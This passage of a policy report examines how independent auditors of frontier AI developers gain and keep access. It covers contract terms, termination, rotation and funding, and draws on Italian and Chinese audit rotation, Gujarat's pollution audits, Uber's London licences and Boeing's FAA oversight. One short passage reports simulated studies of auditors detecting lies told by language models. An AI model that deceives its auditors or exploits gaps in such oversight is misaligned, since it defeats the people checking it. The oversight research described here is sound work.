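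The lack of a standard may explain why each evaluator has different terms, but not why the access is so narrow. There was no standard a month earlier either, when Anthropic gave METR much more access. Still, OpenAI has loosened its terms somewhat since June, when its staff had to approve METR's summary. Apollo's four months amount to 24 person-months, far more than either summer visit.

These agreements are also where the hold-up problem is likely to appear first. Apollo has called its pilot a first step towards broader rights, and Transluce's second visit and METR's second assessment both depend on further agreement with OpenAI. All three may therefore be reporting on the company while hoping it will grant them more access.

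### Fixed, flexible and continuous terms

Charnock and colleagues compare three ways of setting the length of an assessment. One is a fixed term, which ends on an agreed date. Both sides can plan around that date, so developers may be more willing to accept a fixed term. But nobody knows how long the work will take until the evaluators understand the systems, and a deadline discourages them from investigating a surprising result in the final week. The investigators at OpenAI needed three times as many days as they had planned.

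A flexible term runs until the evaluators have finished an agreed set of tests, or have enough evidence to answer each question with an agreed level of confidence. This gives them time to rerun a test that failed, but makes the developer's commitment less predictable. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting the term with a maximum length or a rule that both sides must agree to any extension. The maximum is safer for the auditor, because a developer that can refuse an extension can stop the work just as it becomes uncomfortable.

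Evaluators on a continuous term can investigate an incident without negotiating a new contract, watch changes as they happen, and check that a fix still works months later. The developer also avoids setting up each visit from scratch. Charnock and colleagues prefer this arrangement and want the evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They accept periodic reviews with flexible terms as a stopgap.

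Charnock and colleagues concede that continuous assessment is resource-intensive. The developer has to keep supervising the evaluators and protecting its secrets, and few organisations are qualified to do the work. Placing six evaluators at each of five developers would require 30 full-time evaluators, many of whom would have to give up research or pre-release testing. Working closely with a developer for a long time can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Charnock and colleagues accept that periodic reviews might work as well with fewer resources where internal systems change slowly, though they expect such cases to be rare.

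Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of that size would spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents. He offered no figures, but the Hugging Face investigation partly supports his point, since three people could not read everything about even a single incident.

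### What resident inspectors have that METR lacks

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent examiners at large banks. Slaughterhouses face a stricter rule than banks or nuclear plants. They may not slaughter or dress animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present.

The comparison holds for the desks and the daily contact, but the law gives these inspectors their access, and the company they inspect does not decide whether to renew it. Slaughterhouses even depend on their inspectors, since a plant that shut its inspector out would have to stop work. An AI developer that ended METR's access could continue training its models without interruption.

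A contract can only partly protect an auditor's access from the developer. Even under Illinois's statutory audits, developers will be able to choose a different firm each year. Until a law secures the term of an auditor's access, the auditor has to rely on whatever contract terms the developer will accept.

### A minimum term with a long notice period

A team that needs two months to learn a developer's systems spends half of a four-month term learning them, a sixth of a one-year term, and a twelfth of a two-year term. Most of the gain comes from extending the term to one year, so one year is a reasonable minimum for such a team. A one-year term with quarterly reports would also give the auditor time to report a flaw, wait for the fix and test it.

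If the auditor's contract has a fixed end date, the threat of losing access returns as that date approaches. The contract could instead continue after the first year until nine months after the developer gives notice, with access unchanged during the notice period. The developer could still dismiss an auditor that had just published a damaging report, but the auditor would have time to publish about three more, so the developer would gain little by dismissing it to suppress the next finding.

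A minimum term also protects a bad auditor from dismissal. The contract could therefore begin with a trial of two or three months, after which either side could leave without giving a reason. The auditor should be free to publish what it found during the trial even if the developer doesn't keep it on. Otherwise the developer could keep bad findings from becoming public by ending the contract.

### Ending access only for stated causes

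After the trial, the developer should be able to end the contract early only on grounds listed in it. Reasonable grounds include leaking confidential information, deliberately exceeding the agreed access and hiding a conflict of interest. The list should not include unfavourable findings or disputes about methods.

The security ground for ending the contract should require that the auditor exposed the developer's confidential information or was seriously careless in protecting it. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a contract that let the developer leave after "any security incident" would have let it dismiss METR over either one.

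A developer that suspects a leak can't wait for a hearing, so it should be able to suspend access immediately. An independent person could then have ten working days to decide whether the suspension is justified, and access would resume if they made no decision by then. If one evaluator is at fault, the auditing organisation should be able to replace that person and continue the assessment. The same limits should apply to a developer's right to approve team members, because a company that can reject every candidate can end an assessment without terminating the contract.

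Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published, as one way to ease its concerns about its reputation. Such a clause might persuade a hesitant developer to try a first assessment. In a longer arrangement, it would remove most of the protection described here, since the developer could leave whenever the findings were bad.

### Reasons for refusing access

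No contract can list every file an auditor will need. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators receive whatever they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Apollo's agreement makes a useful start by listing three acceptable reasons, but one of them, "intellectual property", could cover almost anything in a company whose main asset is its methods. The developer should therefore also have to explain what harm would follow if a vetted evaluator saw the material on a company laptop.

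A deadline for answering the auditor's requests matters as much as a reason for refusing them. If the developer has not answered within, say, five working days, the request should count as refused under the contract and be logged. Otherwise the developer can refuse a request simply by delaying its answer.

Developers can sometimes offer auditors more queries and computing capacity in place of deeper access to a model's internal workings. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied all three. Their first two experiments tested small purpose-built classifiers. Extra queries and computing capacity mattered more than deeper access for measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input. In a third experiment, on detecting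 lies told by four large language models, some access to their internal workings was crucial, and more queries and capacity helped modestly.

These audits were simulated and differ greatly from the work of an embedded team, which also has to judge how people behave. They still support a clause requiring a developer that refuses one kind of access to offer more of another, as long as the auditor decides whether the substitute is good enough. An auditor checking whether the developer is deceiving it should be slow to accept a substitute.

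### The right to say that access was refused

Whenever the developer refuses, narrows or ends the auditor's access, the auditor should be able to publish that fact, the date and the developer's stated reason, but not the protected information itself. METR can already publicly dispute redactions at Anthropic, and Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. METR and Redwood lacked a comparable right after their summer pilot at OpenAI.

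The public can learn a lot from an announcement that a developer ended an audit early, even if the findings stay secret. Suppose that one audit in ten finds something so bad that the developer would end the auditor's access to hide it, and that developers end 2 per cent of the other audits for innocent reasons. Of 1,000 audits, 100 would end early because of a bad finding and 18 for innocent reasons. Someone who knew only that an audit had ended early should therefore put the chance of a bad finding at 100 in 118, or about 85 per cent.

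Judging developers by the same arithmetic is unfair to the 18 with innocent reasons. An independent person could clear them by confirming the reasons they gave, which is another argument for having such a person.

Auditors may hesitate to use this right because other developers might not invite an auditor known for complaining in public. The contract should therefore require the auditor to publish its log of refusals with each quarterly report. This makes publication routine, so no auditor has to choose between speaking up and keeping its access. The right must also outlast the contract and cover unfinished work, and the developer must promise not to sue over good-faith testing and reporting. RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent assessments, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

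All these clauses have the weakness that somebody must enforce them. A nonprofit auditor that receives no fee may struggle to show a financial loss in court, and by the time it won, the systems it wanted to examine would have changed. A regulator could make the clauses a condition of the developer's permission. If the developer then refused the auditor access without explanation, the regulator could start its own review, which the developer could not refuse.

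## Deciding how long one auditor should stay and who pays

A contract that stops a developer from dismissing its auditor also allows the auditor to stay for years. Over that time, the auditor's evaluators learn where the developer's systems are weak, but they may also grow too friendly with the people they are checking. The best length of stay depends on how fast each happens and on whether the auditor needs to please the developer to keep its work.

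### Knowledge, familiarity and the fear of losing a client

Suppose a new team finds 30 per cent of a developer's serious problems in its first year, 50 per cent in its second and 60 per cent in every later year, as it learns which logs and answers to trust. It reports everything it finds in the first year, but the share it reports then falls by ten percentage points a year as it grows familiar with the developer's staff. For example, an evaluator who eats lunch with the monitoring team every day may accept its word that a weakness is trivial.

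| Year | Problems found | Share of findings reported | Problems reported | Yearly average if the auditor leaves after this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 45% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 48% | 41% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | 42% | 41.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 38.5% |

With these invented figures, the best term is four years, and three is almost as good. If familiarity subtracted only five points a year, the best term would be five years. If the developer rebuilt its systems so often that old knowledge was of little use, there would be less reason to keep the same auditor.

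The table assumes that the developer cannot dismiss the auditor. If the developer instead chooses and pays the auditor, and decides every year whether to keep it, the auditor may hold back findings in the hope of another year. If that hope makes it hold back half of what it would otherwise report, an auditor that stays six years reports only about 22 per cent of serious problems on average, even though it has no reason to hold back in the sixth. A new auditor every year, with no hope of returning, would report 30 per cent. An auditor that holds back to win a renewal but loses the client after a year reports 15 per cent, the worst result, because it has neither experience nor independence. Keeping one auditor on yearly renewals for six years is better than changing it every year only if the auditor still reports at least three-quarters of what it would without that pressure.

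The pressure on an auditor to please its client is greatest at the start of its term. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from a client it could keep for six years, with a renewal each year. It has $10 million of future profit to lose at the first renewal and $2 million at the fifth. If a damaging report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, the report costs the auditor $5 million on average in the first year, $1 million in the fifth and nothing in the sixth.

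A single long, non-renewable term removes this pressure. It also removes a reward for good work, so someone other than the developer, such as the regulator, needs the power to dismiss a careless auditor.

### Italy's nine-year limit

Financial auditing offers a test of this reasoning. From the mid-1980s, Italian listed companies had to appoint an audit firm for three years, could reappoint it twice, and then had to change firms. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, compared audit quality across the three terms using non-financial companies' accounts from 1985 to 2004. They looked for unusual accounting entries that raise reported profit before any cash arrives, and assumed that more cautious accounts reflect a better audit.

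Auditors became more cautious in the third term, when they could not win another. Companies also recognised losses sooner in that term, and investors seemed to trust their reported earnings more. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta cite one model in which auditors plan their lowest-quality work for the final period. The Italian results instead fit another model they cite, by Lu and Sivaramakrishnan, in which auditors start out lenient and become stricter.

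However, an audit firm in its third term also knows its client best, which could explain part of the improvement. Italy's disciplinary record suggests that it does. Of the measures the stock exchange regulator took against audit partners between 1992 and 2004, 58 per cent concerned auditors in their first three years with a client, and the rate fell in each later term. If only the hope of reappointment mattered, the rate in the second term should have been about as high as in the first.

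Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, used Italian evidence to argue against compulsory changes of audit firm. They found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. New firms initially offered a discount, then charged abnormally high fees that more than made up for it.

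In both studies, the early years are the weakest, which is evidence against short terms. The 2016 study also provides some evidence for ruling out reappointment. Italian legislators ruled it out in 2006, when they replaced the three renewable terms with a single nine-year term, but the 2016 study's data end too early to show whether this improved the first years.

Regulators elsewhere have drawn different conclusions from the wider evidence, which a review by ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, calls inconclusive. American law requires the lead partner on an audit, the senior accountant responsible for it, to hand over at least every five years, but lets the firm stay (Lennox, 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*). European regulators require both the partner and the firm to change (Pettinicchio, 2020, *Empirical evidence*).

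### The last year before a handover and the first year after it

Chinese audit partners must also hand over a client after five years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied the effects in 6,341 yearly audits of listed companies from 2006 to 2010. According to CUHK Business School, they found that a partner was more likely to make a company correct its draft accounts in the last year before a compulsory handover. Zhang attributes this to the partner wanting to clean up the accounts before a colleague sees them. Audits also improved in the new partner's first year, which fits the idea that a newcomer questions what a predecessor had accepted.

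This differs from Italy, where the first years were the weakest. One likely reason is that a new partner in the same firm inherits its files, staff and methods, while a new firm has to start again. The countries and the measures of quality also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The benefit in the last year depends on the partner actually leaving. Chang, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that many Chinese partners stepped down voluntarily in their fourth year and came back a year later. In the year before they left and the first two years after they returned, these partners were less likely to attach a formal reservation to a company's accounts, even though the quality of the accounts had fallen. CUHK Business School points out that close ties between outgoing and incoming auditors also weaken rotation, because a friend is less likely to expose a predecessor's mistakes. A rotation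 rule for AI evaluators would therefore need to require a minimum absence of several years and give an outsider some say in who takes over.

### Gujarat's experiment with who pays

Rotating auditors does little good if every new auditor depends on the client for its fee. In Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. A firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of collecting and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

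Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
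3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically ten days later and without warning.
4. In the second year, the pool paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely put a plant's readings below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

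Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in an independent survey about six months after the last audit visit. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. By contrast, doubling the number of inspections in the same state had barely improved compliance.

This experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant under that system got all the parts. Separating the effects would have required giving some plants only randomly assigned auditors, others only central payment, and so on. Duflo and colleagues have evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but it comes from comparisons that were not randomized.

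They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could still bribe an auditor who received a generous flat fee. If plants chose their own auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with repeated readings. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring anything. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part might therefore get much less than a quarter of the benefit.

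The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, but the auditor can still hope that a lenient report will bring next year's contract.

Repeating the readings would be harder in AI. A system with 16 material changes a year has about a 35 per cent chance of changing within ten days, so the developer would have to preserve the version the auditor tested. A second team could then rerun a sample of attacks on a safeguard or reread a sample of transcripts. It would struggle to check a judgement such as whether managers take safety seriously, because two honest evaluators might disagree.

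### How few evaluators there are

Random assignment and rotation both need enough qualified auditors. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models. Far fewer could take over an embedded assessment. METR lists about 25 technical staff besides its leaders, and its six people at Anthropic are equal to about a quarter of that number.

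A handover loses little time, since two months of learning take up only 4 per cent of a four-year term. The greater risk is that the new team is less able than the old one. *Mandatory Partner Rotation and Audit Quality*, which uses the internal records of a large American audit firm, finds that a compulsory change of lead partner improved audits in the year of the change at the firm's larger offices but made them worse at smaller ones. Changes also went better when the new partner had expertise in the client's industry. AI evaluators are more like the smaller offices because they have few specialists ready to take over.

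One theoretical result supports compulsory rotation for AI auditors. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta cite work by Gietzmann and Sen, who find that compulsory rotation is worth its cost only in thin markets, where a few clients matter a great deal to each auditor. AI auditing is such a market because there are only a handful of frontier developers, but it is also short of auditors, which makes each change more expensive. A regulator could reasonably set no limit on an evaluator's stay until at least two others can replace it, as long as the developer cannot decide whether the evaluator stays.

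Staff are scarcer than money, at least at METR, which is funded by donations. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it competes for staff with the developers it assesses. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, names hiring as the main limit on its work.

METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, within limits, but it now refuses gifts made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. But NPR quotes METR as admitting that its free use of the companies' models and its work on unreleased ones "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". METR also shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with them.

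Larger firms could add capacity, but they bring conflicts of interest. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess and should not depend on it financially. Yet one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, also works with Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. An auditor that sells other services to its client could lose that business as well as the audit fee if it publishes an unfavorable finding. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recalls that Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

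### Changing people, overlapping terms and second opinions

An evaluation organisation can keep working with a developer but rotate the staff it assigns there. This keeps the organisation's tools and methods in place, and may bring the fresh look that Chinese audits seem to have gained from a new partner. Secrecy makes the handover harder. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, so a colleague who joins later starts with little knowledge of the developer. Rotating staff also does not make the organisation less dependent on the developer's goodwill.

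Overlapping terms reduce the loss of knowledge. Suppose a team of six replaces two people every eight months, so that each stays for two years. If each newcomer needs two months to learn the systems, the team loses 8 per cent of its working time, the same as if it replaced all six every two years. But with staggered replacements, four of the six have at least eight months' experience at every change.

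*Staggered Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality* (2022) supports this approach. It studies audits signed by two partners, comparing those where the partners changed at different times with those where both left at once. Staggered changes were associated with more corrections to draft accounts, fewer later restatements and fewer sanctions against the auditors. Better-run firms may be more likely to stagger their changes, but the pattern also held where rotation rules forced the change.

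A developer can also host several evaluators at once, as OpenAI agreed to do with four in November. These four have mostly separate tasks, which spreads the work but provides few second opinions. If two evaluators examine the same safeguard and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of reporting a flaw, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one will report it. A developer also gains less by dismissing one evaluator if another is already examining the same safeguard. However, the developer can make them compete for access by giving more to the milder one.

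Two evaluators may be less independent of each other than they look. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping people and funders in the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another organisation, Guidelight, used to work for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds help support METR.

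Bak-Coleman dismisses warnings of human extinction from AI as crank claims, which colours his account. Shared funders and career ties are a reason to choose a second evaluator with different funders and methods, though they don't show that any particular finding is wrong, and some overlap is unavoidable in such a small field. Donors who fear a catastrophe could push an evaluator towards alarming conclusions, while a developer's influence would push it towards reassuring ones.

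### A common fund for auditors

Donations let evaluators avoid depending on developers' fees, but they can be unpredictable and come from only a few donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a single gift of $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI does not audit developers, but an auditor with one dominant donor would also have to worry about whether that donor would renew its funding. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the plans for external assessment that followed the White House accord left the question of payment open.

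Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and set standards for assessors. Each developer would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 spending levels. If an embedded evaluator cost $1 million a year, including computing, even a $10 million contribution would pay for a team of six and leave $4 million for a second team to repeat some of the first team's tests. The fund could also buy the computing that METR now gets free.

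This resembles the central pool in Gujarat, except that a developer that disliked a report could stop contributing to a voluntary fund. Each auditor would lose less than if its only client left, because other developers would still be paying, but the fund's managers might become cautious about whom they appointed. A legal duty to contribute would prevent developers from withdrawing.

Paying auditors from a central fund doesn't guarantee them access either, so developers must be required to accept the auditor the fund chooses, as the plants in Gujarat were. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period. The fund could enforce that limit and postpone a rotation if no competent replacement was available.

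Even with a fixed term and a central fund, an evaluator may hope to work for the developer later. Koivula and Tlaie list such moves as a threat to independence, and the temptation grows as a term nears its end. The fund could bar evaluators from joining a developer for a year after assessing it, but this might deter the specialists developers are already trying to hire. Paying evaluators during that year would help. At $500,000 each, a team of six would cost $3 million, or $750,000 per year over a four-year term.

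## Writing the renewal procedure, with a worked schedule

A regulator that has chosen how long a permission lasts still has to decide how it ends. It must specify who has to prove what, by what date, and what happens if nobody decides in time.

### Who has to prove what

A London minicab company needs an operator's licence from Transport for London (TfL). TfL must grant the licence if it is satisfied that the company is "fit and proper", for five years or any shorter period it considers appropriate (*The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court*, High Court, 2019). If TfL is unsure, the company gets no licence, so the company bears the burden of proof. The July version of the FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government for emergency suspensions, because the Secretary of Commerce must make a written finding to keep one in place.

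Suppose a review leaves a regulator 60 per cent sure that a model is safe enough. If the developer must make the regulator 90 per cent sure of this to renew the permission, the permission ends. If the regulator must be 90 per cent sure that the model is not safe enough to end the permission, it continues. The outcome depends on who has the burden of proof whenever the regulator is between 10 and 90 per cent sure that the model is safe enough, and with present testing methods many frontier models may fall in that range.

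A reasonable rule would put the burden of proof on the developer for a first release and for anything it has changed since the last decision, because the developer holds the evidence. For an unchanged model with a clean record, the regulator should have to give a specific reason for refusing renewal. After a serious incident, or if logs are missing, the burden for the affected part of the model should return to the developer.

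An AI regulator should decide whether a developer meets the ordinary test for a permission before choosing how long the permission lasts. In 2018 a magistrate gave Uber a 15-month licence, and a taxi drivers' group argued that this was a trial for a company that had not yet shown its fitness. Both sides agreed that she had no power to apply a lower test in return for a shorter licence. The High Court found that she had applied the ordinary test first and then chosen a period that would let Transport for London check Uber's recent changes. If an AI regulator lowered the test for short permissions, it could use one-month permissions to allow the release of models that nobody is prepared to vouch for.

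### What happens if nobody decides

If the earlier model's permission lapses when nobody has decided on renewal, the developer loses the $150 million a month that the model earns, while delay has little effect on the responsible official. The official can then get a concession just by delaying the decision. If the permission continues instead, the developer gains by answering slowly and disputing every request, and the regulator may drop a condition to finish the matter.

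TfL's licensing of individual drivers shows the harm a lapse can cause. The system failed widely in 2025, and Deighton Pierce Glynn's *High Court Grants Permission in Landmark Challenge to TfL's Private Hire Licensing* (2026) reports that thousands of drivers could not work because TfL had not decided on their renewals in time. Carrying passengers without a licence is a crime (11KBW, 2026), so drivers could not keep working while they waited. Deighton Pierce Glynn represents the drivers, but TfL has made goodwill payments for the delays. These came to about £7.6 million for nearly 18,000 drivers, or roughly £420 each, according to TaxiPoint's *'STAGGERING INCOMPETENCE'*.

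The better default depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Let $\pi$ be the chance that it is too dangerous to continue, $h$ the harm it would then do each month, and $v$ the monthly value that the developer and its users lose if a safe model stops. A lapse does less expected damage than a continuation if

$$\pi h > (1-\pi)v.$$

If $v$ is $150 million and $\pi$ is 5 per cent, a lapse is better only if $h$ exceeds $2.85 billion a month. If a review has just found a serious flaw and $\pi$ is 50 per cent, $h$ only has to exceed $150 million a month.

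Nobody can measure $\pi$ on the day a permission ends, but the regulator can base the default on facts that correlate with it. If the developer submitted a complete application on time and no serious finding is open, the permission could continue once, for 30 days. Otherwise it would lapse. An independent panel would decide any case still open after the 30 days.

| Default if nobody has decided | Who gains from delay | Likely abuse |
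|---|---|---|
| Permission lapses | Officials who want a concession | Stalling a sound application |
| Permission continues without limit | The developer | Slow answers, while the safety evidence gets older |
| One 30-day continuation for a complete application, then a panel decides | Either side, but only briefly | Arguments over whether the application was complete |

### Uber's licences in London

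TfL and the courts have varied the length of Uber's licence more than almost any regulator has done for one company.

| Date | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5 years | Full legal term |
| May 2017 | 4 months | TfL had not finished its investigation |
| September 2017 | Refused | Uber had misled TfL about bookings and had software that could evade regulators |
| June 2018, on appeal | 15 months | TfL could test Uber's recent changes |
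| September 2019 | 2 months | TfL needed more information |
| November 2019 | Refused | Unauthorised drivers had carried passengers |
| September 2020, on appeal | 18 months | Uber had fixed the failings, but TfL should monitor it |
| March 2022 | 30 months | Uber had met requirements on drivers' rights |
| September 2024 | 30 months | No details at the time |

The reason given in 2022 comes from The National's *Uber's London licence extended by two and a half years* (2022). The latest licence lasts until March 2027, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027* (2024).

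Uber's conduct did not reliably improve under the 15-month licence. A change to its systems let unauthorised drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts, and they made at least 14,000 uninsured trips (TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper to hold*, 2019). TfL also said in that statement that Uber had better leadership and was more open with TfL. In 2020 the judge in Uber's appeal found no evidence of a cover-up and accepted that Uber had closed the gaps in its systems (Local Government Lawyer's *Uber wins appeal over refusal of London PHV licence, with judge ruling*).

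The longer licences since then suggest that TfL trusts Uber more, but TfL chose their length, so they aren't independent evidence that passengers are safer. The licensing history is better evidence that refusal changes behaviour, since Uber made large changes both times TfL refused it a licence. A five-year licence in 2018 would have postponed the next scheduled decision until 2023, though it could still have required the same independently verified report from Uber every six months.

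Both interim licences ended in a refusal. When TfL granted the two-month licence, Florence Eshalomi, who chaired the London Assembly's transport committee, asked what TfL would learn that it had not learned in 15 months (London Assembly's *Uber Licence extension* (2019)). TfL could have pointed to problems that emerged late in the application. A regulator should therefore grant only one interim extension, and it should state the open question, who must answer it and by when.

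Uber kept operating after each of TfL's two refusals, because the law lets an operator continue while it appeals. It did so for about 19 months in total, longer than the 15-month licence it held between them. Gouriet and Holland, in *Uber and the fit and proper person test*, criticise TfL for not defending its refusals in court. They argue that a court should ask whether the refusal was wrong, but TfL invited the judge to decide afresh whether Uber was fit to hold a licence at the time of the hearing. This let Uber put things right before the appeal. Gouriet and Holland acted for the taxi trade, though they accept that the judge was entitled to his conclusion.

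By 2020, Uber had 3.5 million customers and 45,000 drivers in London, according to Business Recorder's *Uber wins London licence after appeal*. The taxi drivers' association called the company "too big to regulate effectively, but too big to fail".

### Boeing's shortened renewals

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a unit inside Boeing inspect aircraft and issue certificates on its behalf. On 31 May 2022, the day this authority was due to expire, the FAA renewed it for three years instead of the standard five. It had alleged that Boeing managers put undue pressure on members of the unit in 2018 and 2019. The renewal letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) quotes, listed what Boeing had to improve, including the unit's independence, its self-audits and how quickly Boeing corrected faults. The FAA promised to verify the improvements before the next renewal.

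Serious violations followed within the shortened period. The FAA (2025) found hundreds of breaches of Boeing's quality system between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, an employee pressed a member of the unit to approve an aircraft that did not meet the standards so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Investigators blamed both Boeing's lapses and ineffective FAA inspections and audits (Michigan Public, 2025).

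The FAA had also nearly returned a power it had taken from Boeing. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In August 2023, FAA officials asked their superiors to give the power back, citing steady improvement. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024) analysed the officials' own data for the 737 and found that the average number of faults per inspection had risen by nearly three since December 2020. The FAA could not produce criteria for returning the power, and the managers behind the request did not know about open investigations into pressure on Boeing's inspectors.

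After Boeing changed its procedures in June 2023, it did tell the FAA about allegations of interference faster, taking no more than seven days instead of an average of almost six months. But its reports still lacked details the FAA needed, and 15 of the 34 allegations that the DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed stayed open for more than a year.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to carry out agency tasks for another three years, having seen improvements in "most areas" (AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025)). Its agreed deadline for setting measurable criteria for returning powers to Boeing was the end of September, four months after the renewal.

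The FAA then returned the power to issue final certificates in stages, which is a good model for partial renewal. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA found similar production quality in both sets of weeks, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The comparison would have been stronger if Boeing had not known in advance which weeks were the FAA's.

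According to the FAA, production had improved by 2026. The shorter renewal may have helped, but the FAA also capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and proposed fines, so nobody can tell how much the shorter renewal contributed. The clearer lesson is that a regulator needs to write down how it will measure improvement when it grants a shorter period, before it sees the results.

### Europe's expiring medical device certificates

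In the EU, many medical devices need a certificate from a reviewing organization called a notified body. Each certificate can last at most five years. The Council of European Dentists (2026) calls the recertification process costly and bureaucratic. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time And Extend Reassessment* describes an urgent need for more notified bodies and a plan to reassess these bodies less often so that they have more time to review devices.

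When certificates have fixed expiry dates, a shortage of reviewers creates a backlog. Suppose 1,000 medical device certificates last five years, so that 200 expire every year, and notified bodies can renew only 160. After five years, 200 certificates are waiting, and officials must either take usable devices off the market or extend certificates without review. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for devices certified under its older rules to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Stricter new rules also contributed to that bottleneck.

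In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing the five-year limit. Notified bodies would instead review each device periodically according to its risk, and could still set an end date if they had good grounds (A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*). Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that someone would still have to decide how often the periodic reviews happen. The proposal was still in the legislative procedure in March 2026, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Medical devices simplifying the rules EU legislation in progress* (2026).

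Under the change, most certificates would stay valid unless a notified body acted against them, instead of expiring unless renewed. Review backlogs would be less likely to deprive patients of good devices, but a bad device would no longer lose its certificate just because its review was overdue.

An AI regulator can avoid part of this problem by staggering its first expiry dates. If it grants twelve-month permissions to twelve models on the day a law takes effect, all twelve expire together, and a regulator that can decide two cases a month needs six months to decide them all. If the first permissions instead last between seven and twelve months, two can expire each month.

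### Deadlines, appeals and users

TfL reminds operators to renew six months before a five-year licence ends. For a nine-month model permission, the same lead time would leave only three months of experience to judge. Applying 90 days before expiry should be enough if an embedded auditor has been reviewing the model throughout. The regulator could then take 15 days to list anything missing from the application. The auditor would report at least 30 days before the permission ends, and the regulator would publish a provisional decision ten days later. The developer would then have almost two weeks to respond before the final decision, which would come a week before expiry.

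On appeal, the court or panel should consider whether the regulator's decision was wrong on the evidence it had. A developer that has since fixed the problem should make a new application, which the regulator could decide quickly. The model could stay in use during an appeal unless the regulator certified that it was seriously dangerous. In that case its use would stop at once, and a judge would hold a hearing within ten days on whether to let it resume.

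Users need a plan in case renewal is refused, or officials will hesitate to refuse it for a model that many people depend on. The developer should keep an older, permitted model available as a substitute and test that important customers can switch to it. If the danger is not immediate, the regulator could give existing customers 60 days to switch while barring new ones.

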